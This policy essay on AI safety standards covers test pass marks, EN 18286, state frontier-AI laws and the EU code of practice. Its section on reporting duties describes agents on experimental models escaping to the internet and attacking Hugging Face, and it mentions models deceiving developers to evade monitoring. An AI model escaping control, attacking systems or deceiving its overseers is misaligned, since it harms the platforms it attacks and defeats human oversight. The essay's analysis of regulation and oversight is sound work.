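Starting from tolerable harm is the most direct method, though the data are often poor. Suppose a million people a year ask the chatbot about symptoms, and 2% of them need emergency care. Suppose 2% of the urgent cases it fails to refer end in death or lasting injury as a result. A chatbot that misses 5% of urgent cases would then seriously harm 20 people a year. If the regulator will tolerate no more than 10, the chatbot can miss at most 2.5%. If missed referrals are twice as dangerous as assumed, the limit falls to 1.25%.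 This method also gives popular chatbots stricter limits than less popular ones, unless the regulator sets the tolerable harm per user.

If the committee compares the chatbot with an existing technology, it does not have to specify how much harm is tolerable. It could require that the share of urgent cases the chatbot catches be no more than 2 percentage points below that of an established online symptom checker. The committee would test both on the same cases, but it would need many to detect such a small difference. If the two systems give different results on 8% of cases, the test needs about 1,700 cases to give a chatbot that is as good as the symptom checker a 90% chance of passing and one that is 2 points worse a 5% chance. The method also assumes that the old technology was acceptable, and repeated use can lower standards gradually, since each new product may be 2 points worse than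 the last.

For the health chatbot, tolerable harm is the best basis for *p*₀, and the committee can use the human baseline to check whether the result is realistic. It can then base *p*₁ on the performance of the best current system. If that system falls below *p*₀, no chatbot is ready for this use, and the committee should not lower the mark just so that one can pass.

GB/T 45654-2025 does not explain which of these methods, if any, led to its marks of 90%, 95% and 5%. Its test questions concentrate on risky subjects, so a 90% mark does not mean that one in ten ordinary answers may be harmful. But without the reasoning, nobody can tell whether the marks should change when models improve or the number of users grows.

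### Who should choose, and why horizontal standards leave a blank

Engineers and doctors can estimate how many people would be harmed at each possible pass mark and how many products would be excluded. How much harm to accept is a political and moral choice, and a body that answers to the public should make it. For a health chatbot, that could be the medical regulator, after hearing from patients, doctors and developers. Companies have useful data on what their systems can do, but they should not vote on the mark their own products must reach. The organisations that drafted GB/T 45654-2025 included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities and government institutes.

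A horizontal standard cannot make this choice well because, as Bisconti and Galisai argued, the tolerable level varies by use. A committee that works by consensus can also agree more easily on a method than on a number that would take some members' products off the market. Laws usually leave the matter open too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and China's Interim Measures do not prescribe any specific benchmark. GB/T 45654-2025 can state numbers partly because it covers one kind of service, but it still applies the same 90% threshold to insults about someone's age and to the promotion of terrorism.

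A horizontal standard could still set the statistical requirements. For example, it could require every sector standard to specify an unacceptable level of performance and a test that passes a system at that level no more than 5% of the time. The sector committee would choose the level and use the formula to calculate the number of test cases. This would prevent a committee from setting a high pass mark but letting providers test their systems with only 20 questions.

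### Do fixed marks invite training to the test?

Developers who know the pass mark and the type of question will prepare for both, as they do in China. GB/T 45654-2025 suggests that developers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then retest the model, but does not tell them to keep those questions out of the final assessment. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that specialised agencies help companies to pass, much as tutors prepare students for a university entrance exam.

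Preparing for a test can improve the ability being tested. A learner who practises emergency stops for the driving test becomes a safer driver, and a chatbot trained on thousands of varied descriptions of strokes may get better at recognising strokes. Preparation is harmful when it raises the score without improving the ability. Bit Wise points out that the draft standard's tests used simple questions that made no attempt to trick the model, so a model that passed could still give a forbidden answer when someone rephrased the request. The final version's output tests also rely on question banks. The reports of coaching don't compare models' scores on practised and unfamiliar questions, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement is real.

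A regulator could measure this directly. Suppose a model scores 96% on 1,000 questions from the developer's bank and 88% on 1,000 new questions from an independent laboratory, covering the same risks. The 8-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 10 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Either the model has learned the developer's questions or those questions were easier. Either way, the regulator should use the 88% score and fail the model for falling below the pass mark.

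Keeping the whole test secret, including the pass mark, would make coaching harder but would leave honest developers guessing. Euronews (2024) cites a Financial Times interview with a Chinese AI company whose model failed the officials' first round of tests for reasons the company never clearly learned. The model passed later, partly through guesswork. A company in that position may make its model refuse far more than the law requires, to be safe.

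It is better to publish the pass mark, the list of risks and some sample questions, and to have someone other than the developer write the live questions and replace them regularly. Monthly updates do little good if the team that trains the model also writes the new questions. New questions have to be about as hard as the old ones, or the same 90% will mean a different level of safety. With a fixed mark, a developer may still be tempted to stop improving at 91%, so the testing laboratory should publish the score and its margin of error as well as the pass. Hospitals choosing between two chatbots that passed could then see that one caught 94% of the emergencies and the other 99%.

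## Giving a standard legal force

The emergency-referral clause now has test cases and a pass mark, but a chatbot company can still ignore it until someone outside the standards committee makes it binding. There are at least eight ways to do this, which differ in who can act against a company that breaches the clause and what consequences the company faces.

### Eight routes

| Route | How the clause comes to bind | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
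|---|---|---|---|
| Copying into law | A legislature or regulator puts the text into a statute or regulation | Regulator or prosecutor | Fine or sales ban |
| Citing in law | A law orders companies to meet a named standard | Regulator or prosecutor | Fine or sales ban |
| Presumption of conformity | A law sets a general duty and accepts the standard as initial proof of meeting it | The authority that checks products on sale | Loss of the presumption, plus a fine if the company also breached the general duty |
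| Public purchasing | A public body makes the standard a condition of its tender | The buyer, and sometimes a rival bidder | Exclusion from the tender or loss of the contract |
| Licensing | An authority admits only products that meet the standard | The licensing authority | Refusal or loss of the licence |
| Contract | Buyer and seller write the standard into their agreement | The other party | Damages or termination |
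| Insurance | An insurer makes cover depend on the standard | The insurer | Higher premium or an unpaid claim |
| Negligence | A court treats the standard as evidence of reasonable care | The injured person | Compensation |

A legislature that copies a standard into a statute makes the standard free to read, but has to amend the statute to correct even a small mistake. Citing the standard by name is quicker, though readers then have to buy the text. A law can also cite a standard without requiring anyone to follow it. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, among the documents that could support a company's defence.

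Public purchasing needs no new law, but it affects only companies that want to sell to the state. Public buyers in the EU that name a standard in a tender must also accept equivalent solutions. Licensing covers the whole market and takes effect before anyone is harmed, as China's filing system for chatbots does.

A contract can be as precise as the parties like, but its penalties are often modest. Suppose a hospital pays €300,000 a year for the health chatbot, and the contract limits damages to one year's fees. If the chatbot falls below the pass mark and this costs the hospital €1 million, the hospital recovers less than a third of its loss. A harmed patient usually can't sue under the contract.

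Insurance can be harsher. If a policy requires a retest before each release and the developer skips one to save €20,000, the insurer may refuse to pay a €2 million claim over a stroke its system missed. In the United Kingdom, the Insurance Act 2015 limits such refusals by stopping insurers from relying on a breach that could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred.

Negligence is the hardest route for a company to avoid, because it applies without the company's agreement. A patient's lawyer could argue that a careful developer would have run the published test. A court may accept that argument, but it can also demand more than the standard does. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios for weather reports, even though most tug owners had not adopted them.

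### How the presumption works

Since 1985 the EU has limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer organisation BEUC, counts more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades.

If a company follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, an authority that thinks the company has breached the duties the standard covers has to prove it. A company can legally ignore the standard, but it then has to show from scratch that its own approach meets those duties. The purpose of this arrangement, stated in a 2008 European Union decision on product legislation, is to encourage companies to use the standards.

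In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman observed that following the standards can in practice be the only way for companies to demonstrate compliance. *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018), by ECOS, a coalition of environmental groups, calls harmonised standards "quasi-binding".

The presumption does not protect a company from every kind of claim. In *James Elliott Construction*, an Irish builder sued the supplier of stone that had damaged a new building. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish version of a harmonised standard. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law. But it ruled that the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of good enough quality under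 ordinary sales law. Similarly, a hospital could sue over a defective diagnostic tool even if its maker had followed every relevant harmonised standard.

### EN 18286 from request to citation

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to go through the whole EU process for the AI Act. The European Commission made its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matched the final law. Under a Commission guide, such requests have one annex for what the standards must contain and another that lists the standards and their deadlines.

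Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article from the enquiry stage, that JTC 21 approved the project in October 2024. One of its working groups then drafted the text. Seven Commission officials could follow JTC 21's work and give advice, but they had no vote and did not draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act that existed at the time. The European Commission reported a year later that they had found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

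National standards bodies consulted the public on EN 18286 and voted on it between 30 October 2025 and 22 January 2026. Seventeen outside organisations with partner or liaison status, including trade unions and equality bodies, could also comment. The iTeh Standards catalogue shows that the final vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

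The Commission then had to decide whether the text was good enough to cite. Outside consultants normally help with this, but for the AI Act the Commission chose to rely on its own AI Office and research centre. Its officials planned to use the consultants' checklist, which covers whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether tests are reproducible. Under the checklist, requirements should also apply to the product, not to a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 could hardly meet that last criterion, since its purpose is to regulate the company, and the October 2025 draft has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence".

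On 14 October 2026, nearly three years and five months after the first request, the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites EN 18286. The Commission used to publish such citations as notices in the Journal's information series, but after *James Elliott* it moved them to the series for legislation. Member states and the European Parliament can still object formally if they think a cited standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

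### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Article 17 lists 13 things the quality management system must include, such as a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for design and testing, data management, record-keeping, and a clear division of responsibility among managers and staff. It must also include procedures for monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

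The standard turns this list into requirements for organisations of any size in any sector. The draft has clauses on checking suppliers, controlling changes to an AI system, dealing with failures to meet requirements, and reviewing whether the whole arrangement works. Leon Smith explains that "quality" here means compliance with the provider's duties under the Act, not that the product is especially good.

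EN 18286 sets no level of accuracy, robustness or fairness. The X-ray tool described earlier caught 92% of tuberculosis cases in ordinary tests but 78% with images from another hospital. Its maker could follow EN 18286 by planning the tests, recording the results, assessing the risk and assigning someone to deal with it. Whether 78% is acceptable depends on Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness. The presumption for Article 17 does not extend to Article 15, so an authority could accept the company's quality management and still find its product unlawful.

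Similarly, Article 17 requires the quality system to include the risk management that Article 9 describes, but a company does not satisfy Article 9 just by having a place for risk management in the system. JTC 21 is writing separate standards on risk management and the other technical duties, and the draft of EN 18286 has an annex explaining how they relate.

The presumption may not cover Article 17, which concerns the company. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the Act's presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system. Before the standard was cited, Leon Smith wrote that it would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC present it as a clearer route to complying with that article. A company that plans to rely on the presumption in a dispute should have a lawyer check the citing decision against the Act as amended.

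A provider without an adequate quality management system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits. A company that meets Article 17 without following EN 18286 owes no fine. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so these penalties are not an immediate threat.

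### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Companies already had an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, when JTC 21 began work on EN 18286. ISO and IEC had published it in December 2023, and adopting it would have saved time. The Commission examined it and concluded that it was unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall aims differ from those of the AI Act.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, which an organisation usually judges against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants who never find out why. The company may see little risk to its objectives, since nobody will complain and it still fills its vacancies. The Act's definition counts the harm to the applicants regardless of the company's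 objectives. However, ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society.

ISO/IEC 42001 also gives organisations more freedom, because it lets them leave out any of its listed controls, such as documenting where data came from, if they can justify doing so. Leon Smith notes that a harmonised standard may not let providers make arbitrary choices of this kind. If a provider could drop an inconvenient control and keep the presumption, it would in effect be deciding how much of the law applied to it.

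An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, though it can still help the company win a tender or satisfy an insurer. A company that has one does not need to start from scratch on EN 18286, because the draft of that standard includes a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

### If the standards bodies fail

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which give the same presumption as a harmonised standard. The Commission can do this if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not match the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Article 41 also requires that no harmonised standard for the same requirements is cited in the Official Journal or likely to be cited within a reasonable time.

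Common specifications put more pressure on companies than harmonised standards do, because a provider that does not follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it has to repeal the overlapping specifications.

In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use this power, although it was concerned about delays. It preferred to consider guidance for companies, and would look at common specifications again if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. Guidance is faster to produce, but companies that follow it get no presumption of conformity.

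This power addresses some objections to private drafting, because a public institution would write the rules and anyone could read them without paying. But the Commission would have to find the technical knowledge that engineers from industry now contribute to the committees. The power may be most useful as a threat, since it gives companies a reason to compromise before the Commission writes the rules.

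### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has tried to count the interests represented on JTC 21. According to its figures, which Euronews reported in January 2025, 54 of the 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Almost a quarter of these came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society groups made up 9% of the committee.

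The Commission answers with a different count, from a survey of working-group experts that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness began in March 2025. The Commission says the results show that people from civil society, public authorities and universities, together with "independents", make up more than half.

Both counts could be correct if they treat consultants differently. If the 24 consultants among the Observatory's 143 members are counted as independent, the share from outside industry rises from 45% to 62%. Whether consultants should count as independent depends on who pays them. A consultant who advises a trade union and one who advises Google would look the same in the survey, which is why the Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients.

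Even a majority of experts could not adopt a standard alone, because national standards bodies cast the votes. But the experts write the text, and a company that can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for two years has an advantage over a charity that can't. The Commission acknowledges that groups representing wider interests struggle with long procedures, costs and a lack of expertise in standardisation. The EU pays some of these groups to take part. On average, the European consumer group ANEC receives €1.37 million a year for its work on standards in all fields, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives €366,000.

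The Commission also argues that industry must play a central role, since it has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. The convenor of the group that drafted EN 18286 came from Small Business Standards, an organisation that represents small firms, not from a large technology company.

### Closed meetings

Outsiders cannot easily settle the argument about numbers, because JTC 21 does not publish its members' affiliations. Its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and even the Commission says it has no list of employers. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to identify other participants or those people's employers without their consent. Minutes and working documents also stay within the bodies involved. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the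 public newsletter on the committee's work, says that all current projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

CEN and CENELEC reply that they have done more to inform the public about AI standards than is usual in other fields. They point to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. By then the committee has already made many of its choices, and readers can't tell from the draft which companies argued for them.

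Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because such a rule would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but a much weaker reason not to make them disclose those conflicts. An engineer from an AI company could keep drafting if the rule only required her employer to be listed next to her name.

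### Paying to read the law

CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and the income helps to pay for their work. Charging for access becomes awkward when a standard has legal effects. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, mainly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the standards formed part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required their disclosure. In 2023 an American appeals court had similarly allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards that US law incorporates, holding that non-commercial posting was fair use.

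The European judgment has not made access automatic. A letter from the European Commission (2025) shows that a lawyer requested another set of standards on 31 May 2024 and had to apply again in November, using the procedure for challenging a refusal. EN 18286 has had legal effects since its citation in October, so the Court's reasoning should apply to it too, but the iTeh catalogue lists it for sale.

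Drafts are a harder case than finished standards. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also says that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The first argument is a fair reading of the judgment, which was about finished standards. The second is more convincing for a nearly complete draft, which a company might use instead of buying the final version, than for a meeting's attendance list.

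### Technical committees and questions of rights

Most harmonised standards deal with the safety of products such as toys and machines. Under the AI Act, engineers are also expected to help protect fundamental rights. For example, a standard on hiring tools might have to limit how far the approval rates of men and women may differ. Setting that limit is a political and moral choice, as is deciding how much harm from a health chatbot is tolerable.

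In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy for such decisions. BEUC likewise considers the European system ill-equipped for the risks AI poses to consumers. The European Commission conceded in January 2025 that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law might look like a new challenge. It relies on safeguards including its own review of each standard and the right of member states and the Parliament to object.

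EN 18286 largely avoids the problem because it contains no limits of this kind. The draft requires providers to address risks to fundamental rights, but its annex on consulting affected people is only informative, meaning it isn't binding. Leaving out limits keeps the committee from making moral choices for the public, but it leaves many of those choices to the companies that sell the systems. The objection will matter more for the standards on bias and risk management. For those, a committee could specify how to measure a difference in approval rates and leave the limit to a legislature or an equality authority.

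### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took these complaints to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK), arguing that the Commission had failed to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. It complained about the Commission rather than CEN and CENELEC because the Ombudsman investigates only EU institutions.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She first asked about the Commission's responsibility for the standards. The Commission had told the Observatory that it was "not responsible" for their content or how the standards bodies produced them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court had described the Commission's duty to monitor the work in detail. In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting,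 but maintained that it could not interfere with technical content as long as the standards bodies followed the procedures and the text matched the law.

Anjinho was satisfied with much of this but not with the secrecy. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, she pointed out that the Court had never decided whether the public interest might also require disclosing minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness.

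Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for greater transparency, and made several suggestions.

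The outcome clears the Commission but does not endorse the confidentiality rules, which stay in place because the suggestions bind neither the Commission nor CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's request for AI standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved different groups. As a first step, which would need no new law, the Commission could ask them to include a public count of experts by type of employer, with consultants listed by who pays them.

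## Laws that bind AI developers to their own safety frameworks

EN 18286 took more than three years to reach the Official Journal, and it covers only how a company manages quality. California, New York and Illinois have adopted a quicker approach to severe risks from the most capable models. Their laws require each large developer to publish its own safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and penalise a developer that breaks its framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar arrangement but prescribes much more of what a framework must contain.

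### Three states, one template

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws has the full text under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template, and whole paragraphs are nearly identical.

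All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning developers that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it has used 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the laws apply. Only "large" frontier developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, need a safety framework. Smaller ones must publish a short report on each new model and report critical incidents.

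A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

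The framework has to cover ten topics:

- the use of outside standards
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- safeguards
- reviews before release or extensive internal use
- assessment by third parties
- updates to the framework
- security of the model weights
- response to incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The table compares SB 53 with New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE text, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

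| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
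| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws cut the deadline to 24 hours. New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

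### How a promise becomes a duty

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model, and then skips a test, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The developer also commits a violation if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, but failures to follow the framework are not, even if they are honest mistakes.

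Developers can change the promises in their frameworks without anyone's approval. They must review the framework at least once a year, and after a material change they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. None of the laws makes clear which version applies before publication. Suppose a developer drops its promise of outside testing on 1 March, releases an untested model on 5 March and publishes the change on 30 March. The attorney general could argue that the published promise still applied, and the developer could reply that it followed the framework as amended. Legislators could prevent this dispute by making changes take effect only on publication.

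The reporting deadlines are precise, but they apply only to critical incidents, which are narrowly defined. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

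OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Attorney General sued the company in November (California Attorney General, 2026, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*), alleging among other things that it had not followed its own internal policies. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, though an unfair competition claim in the state can rest on the breach of another law.

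### References to outside standards

None of the three laws requires developers to follow a specific standard. The framework only has to describe how the developer approaches (or, in New York, handles) "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. In California, a developer might well meet this requirement by writing that it "consults NIST guidance and adopts what is relevant".

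But a developer that promises to follow a particular standard can be fined for departing from it. NIST's draft advice on benchmark testing, for example, is voluntary for everyone except large developers that have promised in their frameworks to apply it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to mention as few standards as possible.

The states can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least as strict as their own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal document then satisfies the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and breaches state law if it fails to meet them. Illinois accepts a federal document only if it also requires equivalent independent audits.

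A federal law could also displace the state laws altogether. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (April 2026) says the New York and California laws could be prime targets of an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code, published in July 2025, supports duties that the AI Act already imposes on providers of general-purpose models. It contains 12 commitments, each divided into more specific measures. One commitment covers transparency, one covers copyright, and the other ten cover safety and security. Those ten apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

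Commitment 1 requires a provider to write a safety and security framework. The next three commitments cover identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Commitments 5 and 6 cover safeguards and protection against theft, and Commitment 7 requires a report on each model. The last three cover responsibility inside the company, serious incidents, and record-keeping. Commitment 4 requires providers to define levels of risk that are "measurable", or to justify another way of deciding what is acceptable. The American laws only require developers to describe how they define their thresholds.

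The code also covers a broader range of incidents. Providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fit the cybersecurity category even if nobody was hurt.

Signing is voluntary, and in 2025 Meta declined while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, whereas other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate. Relying on the code gives a signatory weaker legal protection than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard can provide. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and has warned that other providers may receive more requests for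 information. It must also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. As with quality management, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, or about 11 days' turnover. In California, a single $1 million penalty would equal about 26 minutes' turnover for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

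*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which three organisations urged the EU to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for enough public expertise to verify claims about computing power and test results.

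### Interpreting Commitment 8

Commitment 8 shows how officials can make a vague duty more precise without rewriting it. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages risk, "owning" particular risks, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture".

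The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines what these measures mean, concentrating on Measure 8.1 because it most needed clarification. It uses three ordinary methods of legal interpretation, based on the wording (literal), the surrounding text and related law (systematic), and the purpose (teleological). It also considers general principles such as proportionality, compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into priorities and a checklist.

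The method matters if, for example, a company makes its head of model development both the owner of cyberattack risk and the person who provides assurance about it. Read literally, Measure 8.1 might allow this, since it calls for four responsibilities but not for four people to hold them. The surrounding text makes this reading less convincing, because Measure 8.3 requires a balanced approach to risk and this executive also has a release date to meet. The purpose counts most strongly against it, since assurance is of little use if people check their own work. Proportionality might allow a small provider to combine some of the other roles or hire an outsider for the assurance.

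An assessor could then ask for two different names, as well as the assurance officer's reporting line and the budget. A second assessor would probably reach the same verdict. A "healthy risk culture" is harder to assess. It is easier to check whether staff have a confidential way to raise concerns than whether they would dare to use it. Interpretive guidance is also less reliable than a clear rule, because a court may interpret the code differently.

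### How measurable are the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The companies generally did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

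The percentages depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them. Other safety-critical industries have had decades of accidents to learn from, so a numerical risk limit is a demanding test for AI companies. A document's score also doesn't show how carefully the company works. These objections apply less to the 52% figure, because it compares the companies with what their competitors had already written down.

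A framework can also contain both precise and very vague clauses. The table sorts some paraphrased examples. Most come from editions published in 2024 and 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

| Clause | Could two assessors agree on whether the developer complied? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: publish risk assessments, including for loss of control | Yes, by checking whether the company has published them |
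| xAI (2025): keep the model's rate of dishonest answers on a named test below one half | Yes, if they run the test in the same way |
| Anthropic (2024): reassess a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of further improvements | Mostly, if they can see internal records and agree how to calculate effective compute |
| OpenAI (2025): apply the highest level of precaution if AI makes a generation of progress take a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Only if they agree on what counts as a generation |
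| OpenAI (2025): treat a model as a high cybersecurity risk if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | No, without a list of bottlenecks and a test |

Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise in the first row. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published the promised assessments for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The xAI clause is just as testable but very lenient, since a model that gave dishonest answers 49% of the time would satisfy it.

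An unclear clause in OpenAI's safety framework led to a dispute over whether the company had followed it when releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework then required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

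OpenAI reads the clause as requiring the extra safeguards only if the model can also act autonomously over long periods. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure this ability. If so, the company could not show by testing that the safeguards had become compulsory. The clause would have been enforceable if OpenAI had named a test of autonomy, or had required the safeguards whenever it could not rule out the ability.

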